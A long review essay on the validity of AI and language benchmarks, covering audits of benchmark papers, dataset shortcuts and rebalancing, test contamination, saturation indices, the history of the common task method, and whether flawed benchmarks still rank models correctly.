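| How realistic is the task? | under 10% complete real-world tasks | 0.146 |
| Does the paper define what it measures? | 78.2% | 0.073 |

The best-known figure, 78.2 percent, comes from the question on which the two reviewers agreed least. They gave the same answer for only 53.7 percent of the papers, but would have agreed on about 66 percent if each had said "yes" at random 78 percent of the time. The double-coded sample is small, but other experts could well have reached a very different figure. Two experts should usually agree on whether a paper contains a clear definition, so many of the definitions were probably vague or had to be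 pieced together from several passages.

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) draws a harsher conclusion from the review, arguing that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless, misleading, and guilty of overselling claims". But a benchmark can be valid even if its authors never defended its validity, and the reviewers found little overselling in the papers themselves. Companies and journalists may still oversell the scores later.

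### Disagreement about the tasks themselves

Contested definitions were a problem for older language tasks too. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues (2023) objected that Schlangen's account assumes people generally understand a task in the same way. They asked 46 NLP practitioners, most of them academic researchers, to rate from 1 to 6 how clearly and consistently the field defines eight common tasks. No task received a 6 from everyone, though translation did relatively well. Ratings ranged from 2 to 6 for both natural language inference, the task behind SNLI, and sentiment analysis, which usually means deciding whether a text is positive or negative. The survey collected impressions of how clear the definitions are, not the definitions themselves, so it can't show how much people's ideas of a task differ.

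Comparing papers gives firmer evidence. For each task, Subramonian and colleagues took the two to four benchmarks that respondents mentioned most and listed the capabilities that each benchmark's creators said it tested. The lists overlapped but often differed. The papers behind two summarisation benchmarks, XSum and CNN/Daily Mail, both listed language understanding. The XSum paper also listed the ability to produce new wording and handle various subject areas, while the CNN/Daily Mail paper listed knowledge from outside the benchmark. This is a problem for the capability argument, which starts from the set of capabilities that a task requires, because researchers working on the same task may start from different sets.

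Subramonian and colleagues separate two reasons to doubt a benchmark. One is a different idea of the task, as in the complaint about SNLI's narrow range that led to MultiNLI. The other is poor measurement of a task that people agree on. For example, many researchers want automatic scores for translations to match human judgments, but doubt that the popular scoring methods do this well. A better scoring method can settle the second kind of dispute, but the first needs an argument about what the task should be. Benchmarks can also change people's idea of a task. Subramonian and colleagues suggest that SQuAD, an influential 2016 dataset, shifted the meaning of "question answering" from searching for information to answering questions about a given passage.

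### Why a definition is not enough

Even if the figure of 78.2 percent were reliable, it wouldn't refute Schlangen, because a paper can define a phenomenon without explaining how it bears on general language competence. GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, is an example. Its creators described the problems and said they are useful for probing "informal reasoning ability". Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid measure of performance on such problems, but want more clarity where people interpret the scores as evidence of logical reasoning. The definition also doesn't establish whether a model that solves the problems can use the same reasoning to follow an argument in a conversation, which is the concern of Schlangen's conditions of exhaustivity and transferability.

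The review had no question about how a capability relates to language competence as a whole, though its reviewers classed far more targets as general capabilities than as specific applications. The closest question was whether authors who compared their results with those on similar benchmarks had offered an explanation for the similarities and differences, and in 144 cases they had.

In a 2021 review, *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues examined a related step, from one dataset to a broader task. They collected 107 papers that had surveyed evaluation problems in various areas of machine learning, and sorted the problems into two groups. One group, problems of internal validity, arises within a single benchmark. For example, the settings of BLEU, a common score for translations, can change a result by as much as 1.8 points, while the two best systems on one translation leaderboard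 were only 0.14 points apart. The review also found that years of reusing the same test sets had caused surprisingly little overfitting on several popular benchmarks.

External validity concerns whether progress on one benchmark carries over to other datasets and to the task they represent. It can fail even when the benchmark has no internal flaws. For instance, models that were better at classifying everyday photographs were not reliably better at classifying chest X-rays. Testing on several datasets helps to detect such failures, but in a random sample of 103 papers from 2016 to 2021, Liao and colleagues found that more than 65 percent used three datasets or fewer.

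A paper can also be wrong about what its benchmark measures. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. BBQ is a benchmark of social bias, but its accuracy ranking was closer to those of reasoning benchmarks than to those of other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Some of the resemblance to reasoning benchmarks may reflect overall model quality, which the analysis didn't remove. Still, checking whether the BBQ paper defines bias would not have revealed the problem.

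### Has practice improved?

Most benchmark papers are newer than the ones Bean and colleagues read. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, used a language model to identify 14,767 papers since January 2022 that introduce or update a way of evaluating language models. About three quarters of them appeared in 2025 or the first eight months of 2026. The share of papers that tested models through interaction, where the model acts and receives feedback, rose from 9.5 percent in the first eight months of 2024 to 28.2 percent in the same months of 2026. This increase may have improved ecological validity. Wang didn't record whether papers define or defend what they aim to measure.

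Other audits from 2026 look at parts of the problem, in different groups of papers:

- Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 34 percent state which risks they leave out.
- Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, examined 522 prominent AI benchmarks. Only 23 percent claim to include any of the conditions that make work in an organisation difficult, such as information spread across several people or the need for someone's approval.
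- Naser Moghadasi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they describe the way they ran their tests. Eight papers on benchmarks for agents, models that carry out tasks by taking actions, averaged 0.38. Four papers on older, static benchmarks averaged 0.66.

Only the reporting of uncertainty appears to be better, and the available figures don't show a trend. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) audited papers from 2024 to 2026 that compare systems by having a language model judge their answers, and found that 45.8 percent reported some measure of uncertainty. Bean and colleagues' figure was 16.0 percent, but the two aren't directly comparable because the papers in the 2026 audit need not introduce a benchmark.

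The same study collected 17 improvements that papers had claimed on MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversational answers. The median improvement was 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 5. With the study's own judges and scoring instructions, a single judge could reliably detect only differences of about 0.54 points or more, and all 17 improvements were smaller than that.

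## What happens to a benchmark after it is published?

A dataset adds to a field's progress only if other researchers use it. Its scores are informative only while systems need the intended ability to earn them and the best systems still get different scores. Many benchmarks are used so little that flaws or high scores never become a problem.

### Most benchmarks attract little use

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) tracks 3,765 benchmarks in NLP and computer vision using Papers With Code, a public catalogue of results. Of the 1,318 NLP benchmarks with at least one result, only 661 had results from three or more points in time. The most popular 10% of NLP datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90% combined.

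These figures may overstate the neglect because the catalogue is incomplete. From a sample of 365 papers, Ott and colleagues estimated that it contained only about a third of the papers that reported record results. But download counts, which don't depend on anyone entering results, show a similar pattern. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) examined 24,065 dataset repositories on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, and found that a small proportion received most of the downloads. The pattern also appears outside language research. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) found 647 papers that introduced driving datasets, and a few of them had the overwhelming majority of the citations.

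To see what makes a dataset popular, Ott and colleagues compared 20 heavily used datasets with 20 little-used ones. Of the popular datasets, 35 percent had their own leaderboard, while none of the unpopular ones did. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading university or company, compared with 20 percent of the others. The popular datasets also tended to serve more kinds of task. The sample is small and the comparison can't establish causes, but neither a leaderboard nor an author at a well-known institution is evidence that a task tests an important part of language competence.

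Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, counted 43,140 uses of datasets in machine learning papers, where one paper using three datasets counts as three uses. More than half of the uses were of datasets from twelve institutions. They also measured concentration within each task with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. It is 0 if papers use all the datasets for a task equally often, and 1 if every paper uses the same one. The median across tasks had reached 0.60 by 2020. For comparison, the World Bank's figure for incomes in South Africa, the most unequal country in its data, was 0.63.

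NLP was a partial exception. Concentration grew more slowly there, and researchers more often made datasets for their own task. In half of the NLP task communities, papers borrowed datasets from other tasks less than 27.4 percent of the time, compared with at least 71.9 percent in half of the computer vision communities.

It is useful for researchers to concentrate on some benchmarks. As Koch and colleagues point out, a community has to focus on a benchmark for a while to find out whether it is valid, and systems are easiest to compare when researchers test them on the same data. But a flaw in a popular dataset affects a large share of a field's results.

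### How researchers repaired visual question answering

Kafle and Kanan (2016), in *Visual Question Answering*, date the first dataset for the task to 2014. The early datasets were small. Agrawal and colleagues compared the dataset they released in 2015 with two that had 1,449 and 2,591 images. Theirs had 204,721 photographs with 614,163 questions, and a set of cartoon scenes. It became one of the most widely used datasets in the area.

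In December 2016, *Making the V in VQA Matter*, by Goyal, Khot and colleagues, showed that a system could answer many questions in the VQA dataset correctly without looking at the pictures. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41 percent of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" was right for 39 percent of those beginning "How many". A system that answered "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without reading the rest, would score 87 percent on those questions. Agrawal and colleagues had told workers to ask questions that require the image. But the workers were looking at the picture as they wrote, and people rarely ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture unless they can see one.

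Goyal and colleagues rebalanced the data by pairing questions with a second photograph. They showed workers 24 photographs similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the same question made sense but had a different answer. A system without access to the images will give the same answer for both photographs, so it gets at least one wrong. Workers found no suitable photograph for 22 percent of the questions. It is hard, for example, to find a picture in which the answer to "What colour is the banana?" isn't yellow.

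They then tested several systems on the old and the new data:

| System | Trained and tested on old data | Trained on old, tested on balanced data | Trained and tested on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the most common answer | 27.4 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| Sees only the question | 48.2 | 41.4 | 43.0 |
| Winner of the 2016 challenge | 60.4 | 54.2 | 59.1 |

On the old data, the system that saw only the question got four fifths of the winner's score. The winner lost about six points when tested on balanced data, and recovered most of them after training on the full balanced set, which was about twice as large as the old one. Its lead over the question-only system grew from 12 points to 16, so looking at the image helped more on the balanced data than on the old data. But a score of 43 without any image is still high, so balancing the data only partly reduced the benefit of guessing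 from the question alone.

Later datasets controlled the questions more tightly. CLEVR, by Johnson and colleagues (2016), consists of computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. A program builds each question from basic steps, such as finding all the cubes, keeping the red ones and counting them. Researchers can then control how often each answer occurs and see which kinds of reasoning a system fails at. GQA, by Hudson and Manning (2019), applied a similar method to real photographs. However, questions built by a program are less varied and natural than those people write.

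This series of datasets shows one way that new-task papers build on each other. Goyal and colleagues identified a specific fault and devised a remedy, and later designers could start from that knowledge. Researchers became better at testing systems, but the scores did not build on each other in the same way, because a 59 on the balanced data is not directly comparable with a 60 on the original.

### Judging two sentences from one

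Language inference datasets had a similar fault. A system that sees only the second sentence of an SNLI pair should do little better than guessing, which would be right about a third of the time. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues tested this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018). A simple classifier given only the second sentence got about 67 percent of SNLI and 53 percent of MultiNLI right.

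The cause was again the way people write. A worker who needs a caption that is definitely false can simply deny something in the original, so words like "nobody" often signal a contradiction. By learning such habits, a classifier that saw only one sentence of each pair scored 67 percent on SNLI, higher than the 60.7 percent that the MultiNLI-trained system of Williams and colleagues scored with both sentences.

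Such results show that a shortcut exists, but not that a particular system uses it. Changing the cue tests this more directly. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) describe an example in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*. In 2019, Niven and Kao found that BERT relied on words such as "not" to pick the correct answer on ARCT, a benchmark of reasoning about arguments. When they altered the items so that these words no longer indicated the answer, language models did poorly.

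Pacchiardi and colleagues then looked for shortcuts in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks used to test large language models. For each benchmark, they trained simple classifiers on features such as a question's words, word pairs and readability. Although these classifiers can't reason about causes or laws, their answers matched the correct ones noticeably more often than chance on nine of the 19 benchmarks, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was above 0.6 on two of the nine, one about corporate lobbying and one about spatial inference.

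It is less clear whether language models use the same cues. Pacchiardi and colleagues compared the accuracy of 44 models on the items that a simple classifier got right with their accuracy on the rest. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did somewhat better on the items the classifier got right, but the team doesn't consider this conclusive, because those items might simply be easier. The classifiers also learned from hundreds or thousands of labelled items from the same benchmark, while a prompted model usually has to pick up the pattern elsewhere. Such shortcuts are therefore probably less of a threat to results from prompting than they were to results from fine-tuning, unless the benchmark was in the model's training data.

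### Contamination

Contamination means that test items, often with their answers, appear in the data on which a model trained. It differs from a shortcut, which is a pattern running through a whole dataset. Keeping test items secret, or writing fresh ones by the same procedure, helps against contamination but not against shortcuts. To expose a shortcut, researchers need items built in a different way, such as the paired photographs. (Developers can also train a model on other examples of the same kind of task, which raises its score without any leak.)

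SWE-bench Verified is a recent case of contamination. Its 500 problems come from 12 software projects written in Python. A model receives the project's code and a plain English description of a fault, and has to write a fix. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older version, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. But the projects are public, so the original fixes are online.

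In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and recommended that other developers stop too. Its researchers had used GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some problems. Google's model did this for one problem when given only its identification code.

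There were also signs that such knowledge raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a setting with a specific name that the problem description didn't give. The model's written reasoning included the fact that the project had added a setting of that name in a later version. These cases are good evidence of contamination, but OpenAI didn't estimate how many points contamination adds to a typical score.

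### How models overtook GLUE and SuperGLUE

A benchmark can also stop being useful because systems get too good at it. GLUE appeared in 2018 with nine tasks, one of them based on MultiNLI. In little more than a year, pretrained models passed the estimated score of people without special expertise. By then the same team had published SuperGLUE, on which the best baseline trailed people by almost 20 points. By January 2021, systems had outscored people on SuperGLUE too.

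A benchmark may still be useful after models pass its human score. The human scores for GLUE and SuperGLUE came largely from crowd workers, and a careful expert might score higher. A benchmark on which people score 90 also still separates a model that scores 91 from one that scores 96.

### Measuring saturation

For this reason, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) leave human performance out of their definition of saturation in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are approaching the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are that close but not yet approaching that limit, they call the benchmark stagnated, since a new kind of model might still clearly outscore the rest.

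They turned this into a number that compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. Scores are written as shares, so 92 percent is 0.92. The calculation has three steps:

SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap between the two scores, which is roughly how much the gap would vary by chance if researchers repeated the test with different items of the same kind. R is the gap divided by SE. The saturation index S is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls toward 0 as R grows. Akhtar and colleagues call S values from 0.7 to 0.9 high, values of 0.9 or more very high, and values below 0.01 very low.

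The choice of m, the effective number of test items, matters a great deal. Normally, m would be n, the actual number of items. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of n instead, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have tiny standard errors and almost always look unsaturated. Suppose the best model scores 0.92 on a test of 1,000 items, and the fifth best scores 0.89:

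| | With the square root of n | With all 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of items, m | 31.6 | 1,000 |
| Standard error of the gap | 7.4 points | 1.3 points |
| Gap in standard errors, R | 0.41 | 2.29 |
| Saturation index, S | 0.85 | 0.005 |
| Category | high | very low |

The same two scores indicate high saturation in the first column and almost none in the second. By the usual 95 percent standard, a gap is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, so the two models are distinguishable when all 1,000 items are counted. It is somewhat reasonable to allow for more uncertainty than the number of items implies, because scores also vary with prompt wording and other settings. But treating 1,000 items as 32 is a very large allowance, and Akhtar and colleagues don't derive it from any measurement of such variation.

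In their results for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 difficult academic questions, the best and fifth-best models were 11.4 points apart. With the square root of 2,500, or 50, as the effective size, the gap is only 1.23 standard errors, which would not be statistically significant. With all 2,500 questions, the gap is about 8.7 standard errors.

### What the saturation study found

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks. They took most of them from developers' official reports on their models, and kept those that appeared in at least five. The sample therefore leaves out the many benchmarks that were never widely used. Of the 60, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

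The count of 29 benchmarks in the two top categories depends on using the square root of the test size. Using the full test size can only lower a benchmark's index, so the count would be at most 29 and perhaps far smaller. When Akhtar and colleagues tried this, only 18.3 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions. The index is thus fairly reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation, but not for estimating what share of all benchmarks is saturated.

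The index also measures only the first of the two conditions in the definition. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far in place of the highest possible score, so the best model is at the ceiling by assumption. LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79 percent. By their own definition this is stagnation, and some of the 29 benchmarks may have stagnated too.

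The study also looked for properties that go with saturation:

- **Age.** High or very high saturation was present in 42.9 percent of the benchmarks released in the previous two years and in 54.5 percent of those more than five years old. This simple trend was not statistically significant. In a regression that included other properties, age was one of the two most consistent predictors.
- **Test size**, the other consistent predictor. Larger tests had lower saturation. The formula partly guarantees this, because a larger test has a smaller standard error.
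- **Secrecy.** Public and private benchmarks had similar levels of saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone is not enough protection. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a substantial benefit.
- **Answer format.** The 28 benchmarks with fixed answer options were about as saturated as the 31 that require a free answer.
- **Who wrote the items.** Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

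Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented quality problems, such as wrong answers or contamination. These 40 were more saturated than the other 20, but they were also about 20 months older on average, so researchers had had more time both to find faults and to raise scores.

### Mastery or lost resolution?

When the best models all get similar scores on a benchmark, they may have mastered the task, or they may still differ in ways the benchmark can't detect. Akhtar and colleagues regard this saturation as neutral in itself, and as good news when the benchmark is valid and models reach its ceiling because they can do what it tests.

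The best models appear to have mastered MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The top five scored between 98.2 and 99.2 percent, a difference of five problems, which is too small to matter to anyone who wants a model to solve problems of this type. But the annotators recorded contamination for MATH-500, so similar new problems would be better evidence of mastery than the original ones.

Scores on a benchmark can plateau because of faults in its tests, as SWE-bench Verified shows. The best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the cause was the models or the problems. At least six experienced engineers examined each of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved reliably. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of these problems. Some tests rejected correct fixes for not using a particular name that was never mentioned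 in the problem description. Others checked for features that weren't in the description.

That comes to about 82 faulty problems, or 16 percent of the full 500. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 84 percent, and a model at 80.9 percent would already be close to that. The share of faulty problems among the other 362 is probably lower, since the engineers examined only the ones that had given a model trouble. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests models, had earlier estimated the benchmark's overall error rate at 5 to 10 percent, and now labels it "Flawed". A model's last few points on such a test may depend more on its memory of the projects than on its skill.

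Phan and colleagues published Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. It was meant to be hard enough that models would score far below the maximum. They collected questions from experts in many fields and discarded those that leading models of the time could already answer. The best score in their paper was 8 percent, partly because of this selection. A test that every model fails is also no more useful for telling models apart than one that every model passes.

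By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 74.2 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That model could use tools, so the two scores come from different conditions, but tools alone can hardly explain a rise of 66 points. In less than two years, the best model was answering about three quarters of the questions on a benchmark built to be extremely hard. The rise is strong evidence that models have become much better at expert academic questions, which test only part of general language competence.

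## Did competition on benchmarks drive progress anyway?

The benchmarks of the 2010s often had vague aims, allowed shortcuts and soon stopped being useful. Yet researchers who competed on them produced the models that now perform most language tasks on request. Perhaps a benchmark can drive progress without a theory of what it measures, as long as better methods tend to score higher on it.

### The common task method

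Competitive benchmarks came to language research after a funding crisis. *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman's obituary of a pioneer of statistical speech recognition, traces the crisis to John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories. Pierce chaired the committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. Three years later he attacked speech recognition, comparing its researchers to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He wrote that they built elaborate systems that did little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody gained any sure knowledge from them. He thought engineering should wait for the science.

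Jelinek joined IBM in 1972, where his group compared algorithms on fixed training and test data with an automatic score. In 1986, Charles Wayne started a speech recognition programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, and had research groups compete in this way. Raji and colleagues call this "common task method" the Common Task Framework. Many researchers complained at first that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten.

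Liberman credits the method with giving newcomers a clear problem and data to work with, and with proving the gradual progress that justified decades of funding. Many small improvements accumulated until speech recognition and machine translation were usable in many applications. The statistician David Donoho, quoted in the course note *Pre-read*, called the framework the idea "most lacking attention in today's statistical training".

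The method also coincided with a growing acceptance of statistical approaches in the field. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, Bob Moore recalls hearing Jelinek speak in 1984 and being sure that his statistical approach couldn't be useful. About five years later, the two began to meet often at DARPA events, and Moore, like much of computational linguistics, gradually came to appreciate the approach.

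### Why a flawed test can still rank methods

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has developed the fullest defence of benchmarks. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) starts from the usual complaints that benchmarks set narrow goals, invite gaming and transfer poorly to the real world. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts these complaints and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians recommended locking test sets away, but researchers put them online and reused them for years. In his view, this worked because the ranking of models carries over from one dataset to another, even though their scores don't. Researchers need only the ranking to choose which method to build on.

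Random labelling errors are the simplest example. Suppose a share α of the test labels is intact and random labels replace the rest. A model whose accuracy would otherwise be s then scores

s′ = αs + (1 − α)p

where p is the accuracy expected on random labels. Take two models that would get 90 and 80 percent right on a task with ten equally common classes, so that p is 10 percent. If 30 percent of the labels are random, the models score 66 and 59. Both scores are far too low, but the better model is still ahead. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt's group proved that when annotators are unreliable, a single label per item is the best choice for ranking models.

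This calculation assumes that the errors affect all models alike, but shortcuts help some models more than others. In Schlangen's imaginary dataset, a program that answers "true" whenever it finds a word for giraffes would outscore a fairly good vision system. So researchers have to test whether a real benchmark ranks methods correctly.

### The evidence from image classification

Most of the tests concern ImageNet, a benchmark in which systems sort photographs into 1,000 classes. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet beat its competitors on ImageNet by about 11 percentage points and helped start the shift to deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers.

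In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 tiny images in ten classes. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percent on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 percent on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the order of the models hardly changed, and on one version of the new test, none of the 13 models that had ranked highest moved by more than one place. Newer and more accurate models also lost less accuracy than older ones, which suggests that years of reusing the test set had not caused the drop.

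That study used ImageNet's classes and models already trained on ImageNet. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) asked whether the same methods would have won if the field had competed on a very different dataset. They built one from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned images from the web. They chose 1,000 nouns outside ImageNet's classes. For each noun, they selected 1,000 images by comparing captions with its dictionary definition, without checking the labels by hand.

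They then trained nine influential network designs from scratch, ranging from AlexNet to designs of the early 2020s. Because they knew the ImageNet order, they limited every design to the same small amount of tuning, set in advance, so that they couldn't keep adjusting a model until it landed in the expected place. The nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, out of 362,880 possible orders. AlexNet scored 57 percent on ImageNet and about 40 percent on ImageNot, while the best design scored 85 and about 60. The best design was about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. Across all nine designs, the improvements relative to AlexNet on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99.

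However, all nine designs were already successes on ImageNet. The experiment shows that they would have counted as successes on ImageNot too, but it didn't include methods that researchers had dropped because of poor ImageNet results. The ranking of close competitors is also less certain. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained the designs on CIFAR-10 alone, the error margins of most of the best ones overlapped.

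Label errors matter more as models become more accurate. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Lucas Beyer and colleagues relabelled ImageNet images, allowing more than one label for each. Among the less accurate half of their models, accuracy on the old and new labels rose together. The two were less closely linked among the more accurate models, several of which matched the new labels better than ImageNet's original labels did. Researchers can use a flawed benchmark to detect large improvements, but not differences as small as the benchmark's errors.

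### Does the order carry over in language?

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, ran a similar test with more than 100 systems from the leaderboard of SQuAD, where systems answer a question by picking out words from a given passage. On new questions about Wikipedia, the source of SQuAD's own passages, F1 scores differed from the originals by only 1.5 points on average. Years of competition had therefore caused little or no overfitting. Miller and colleagues also collected questions about three other kinds of text:

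| Source of passages | Average drop, systems | Average drop, people | Points gained per extra point on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* articles | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit posts | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

Systems that did better on SQuAD generally did better on the new questions too, so SQuAD was a good guide to which system was better. But its scores made the systems look closer to human performance than they were. The best systems matched the human score on SQuAD, but people did much better than the systems on questions about Reddit posts and Amazon reviews.

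*Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) is a closer parallel to ImageNot. It compared the rankings of 20 modelling approaches on 32 question-answering benchmarks. The rankings were similar across benchmarks written by people, even when the passages and questions were very different. Smaller versions of these benchmarks and some computer-generated ones also gave similar rankings. Hardt's argument therefore holds reasonably well within question answering, but these results don't show that one ranking holds across different kinds of language task.

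### How three methods won

Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, a type of neural network that relates all the words of a text to one another in parallel, whereas the recurrent networks it replaced processed them one at a time. It scored 28.4 BLEU on a standard English–German translation benchmark, more than two points above the previous best, and was quicker to train. Hardt attributes its rapid spread to how easily developers could make it larger.

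BERT, a pretrained transformer from another Google team, followed in 2018. After fine-tuning, it reached 80.5 on GLUE, 7.7 points above the previous best, and an F1 score of 93.2 on SQuAD. BERT is the best example of Hardt's argument in language research. GLUE included MultiNLI, which had known shortcuts, and nobody had shown that GLUE's tasks together measured language understanding. Yet the method that scored highest on GLUE proved useful for almost every language task. BERT used shortcuts too, as the altered ARCT items showed, but a single dataset's quirks can't explain a large gain across nine tasks.

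Leaderboards explain less about the third step, the move to large prompted models. In 2020, OpenAI tested GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters, by giving it prompts with a few examples. It scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, while the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0, so anyone choosing by rank alone would have passed it over. Its results were impressive because it hadn't been trained for any of the tasks, a difference the ranking didn't reflect. Developers also had scaling laws to guide them, which suggested that a model's error in predicting text falls predictably as they add data, parameters and computing power.

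### Larger computers and more text

Benchmarks may have merely recorded gains that came mainly from computing power and data. In ImageNot, all nine designs trained on the same images, so more data can't explain why the newer designs did better, though more computation may have helped. The training recipes specified 90 passes through the images for AlexNet and 600 for EfficientNet V2, the best design, which also needs far more computation per image.

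Scale explains GPT-3 better than competition on benchmarks does. GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but more than a hundred times as many parameters. Its training text came mostly from the web, not from datasets in papers that introduced new tasks. But developers also needed methods that improve with scale, such as the transformer, which they first recognised by its translation scores. Competition deserves some credit for finding such methods, but not for the computers or the text.

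### A single dominant approach

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) used interviews and computational analyses to study how AI research came to concentrate on ever-larger deep learning models. They credit this "epistemic monoculture" with great achievements but argue that it has kept the field from solving long-standing problems, such as explaining a system's decisions and reducing its environmental harm.

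*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises Koch and Peterson's argument about benchmarks. Several alternatives to deep learning, such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly after about 2014. Koch and Peterson partly blame benchmarks that reward accuracy above all, because developers can reliably make deep learning models more accurate by making them larger. When prestigious publications depend on record accuracy, they write, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods".

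ImageNot can't answer this objection, because all nine designs it tested were neural networks. Two datasets can rank neural networks identically and both undervalue a method that is less accurate but easier to explain. However, competition also helped overturn earlier orthodoxies, as when statistical methods replaced hand-written grammars and transformers replaced recurrent networks. A benchmark helps an unfashionable method that is already better, but not one that needs ten years of work to become competitive. The harm from the monoculture is hard to measure because nobody knows what the abandoned methods would have achieved. Koch and Peterson regard the monoculture's success as a challenge to the belief that scientific progress requires basic, exploratory research.

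### Why broad benchmarks give unstable rankings

Hardt extends his defence to today's language benchmarks, but with reservations. Developers train models on huge collections of web text, so a weaker model can rank higher because its training data contained more material resembling the test. He suggests fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them. A second problem, which is harder to fix, is that a benchmark with many tasks has to combine the results into one ranking, and there is no perfect way to do this.

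Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare this to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. They adapt a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. With at least three tasks and three models, no method of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- No single task always decides the overall order.
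- If one model beats another on every task, it also ranks higher overall.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.
- The method works for every possible set of rankings.

HELM, a large language-model benchmark, ranks models by how often they beat other models across its tasks. This breaks the third condition, as Zhang and Hardt show with nine tasks and three models, here called A, B and C:

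| Number of tasks | Order of the three models | Order after adding model D |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

At first, A and B are tied with 10 wins each, and C has 7. After D joins, B has 19 wins, A has 16, D has 10 and C has 9. (The paper reports 17 wins for A, but its rankings give 16.) B now leads alone, although A, B and C are still in the same order on every task.

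Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to benchmarks that average scores, but their rankings can be unstable too. A task on which scores vary widely has more influence on the average. Adding random labels narrows the gaps between models, as in the earlier formula, so the task counts for less even though it still ranks the models in the same order. Zhang and Hardt searched for the combination of label noise that would disturb each benchmark's overall ranking the most:

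| Benchmark | Disagreement between tasks (0 to 1) | Pairs of models that swapped order |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% |

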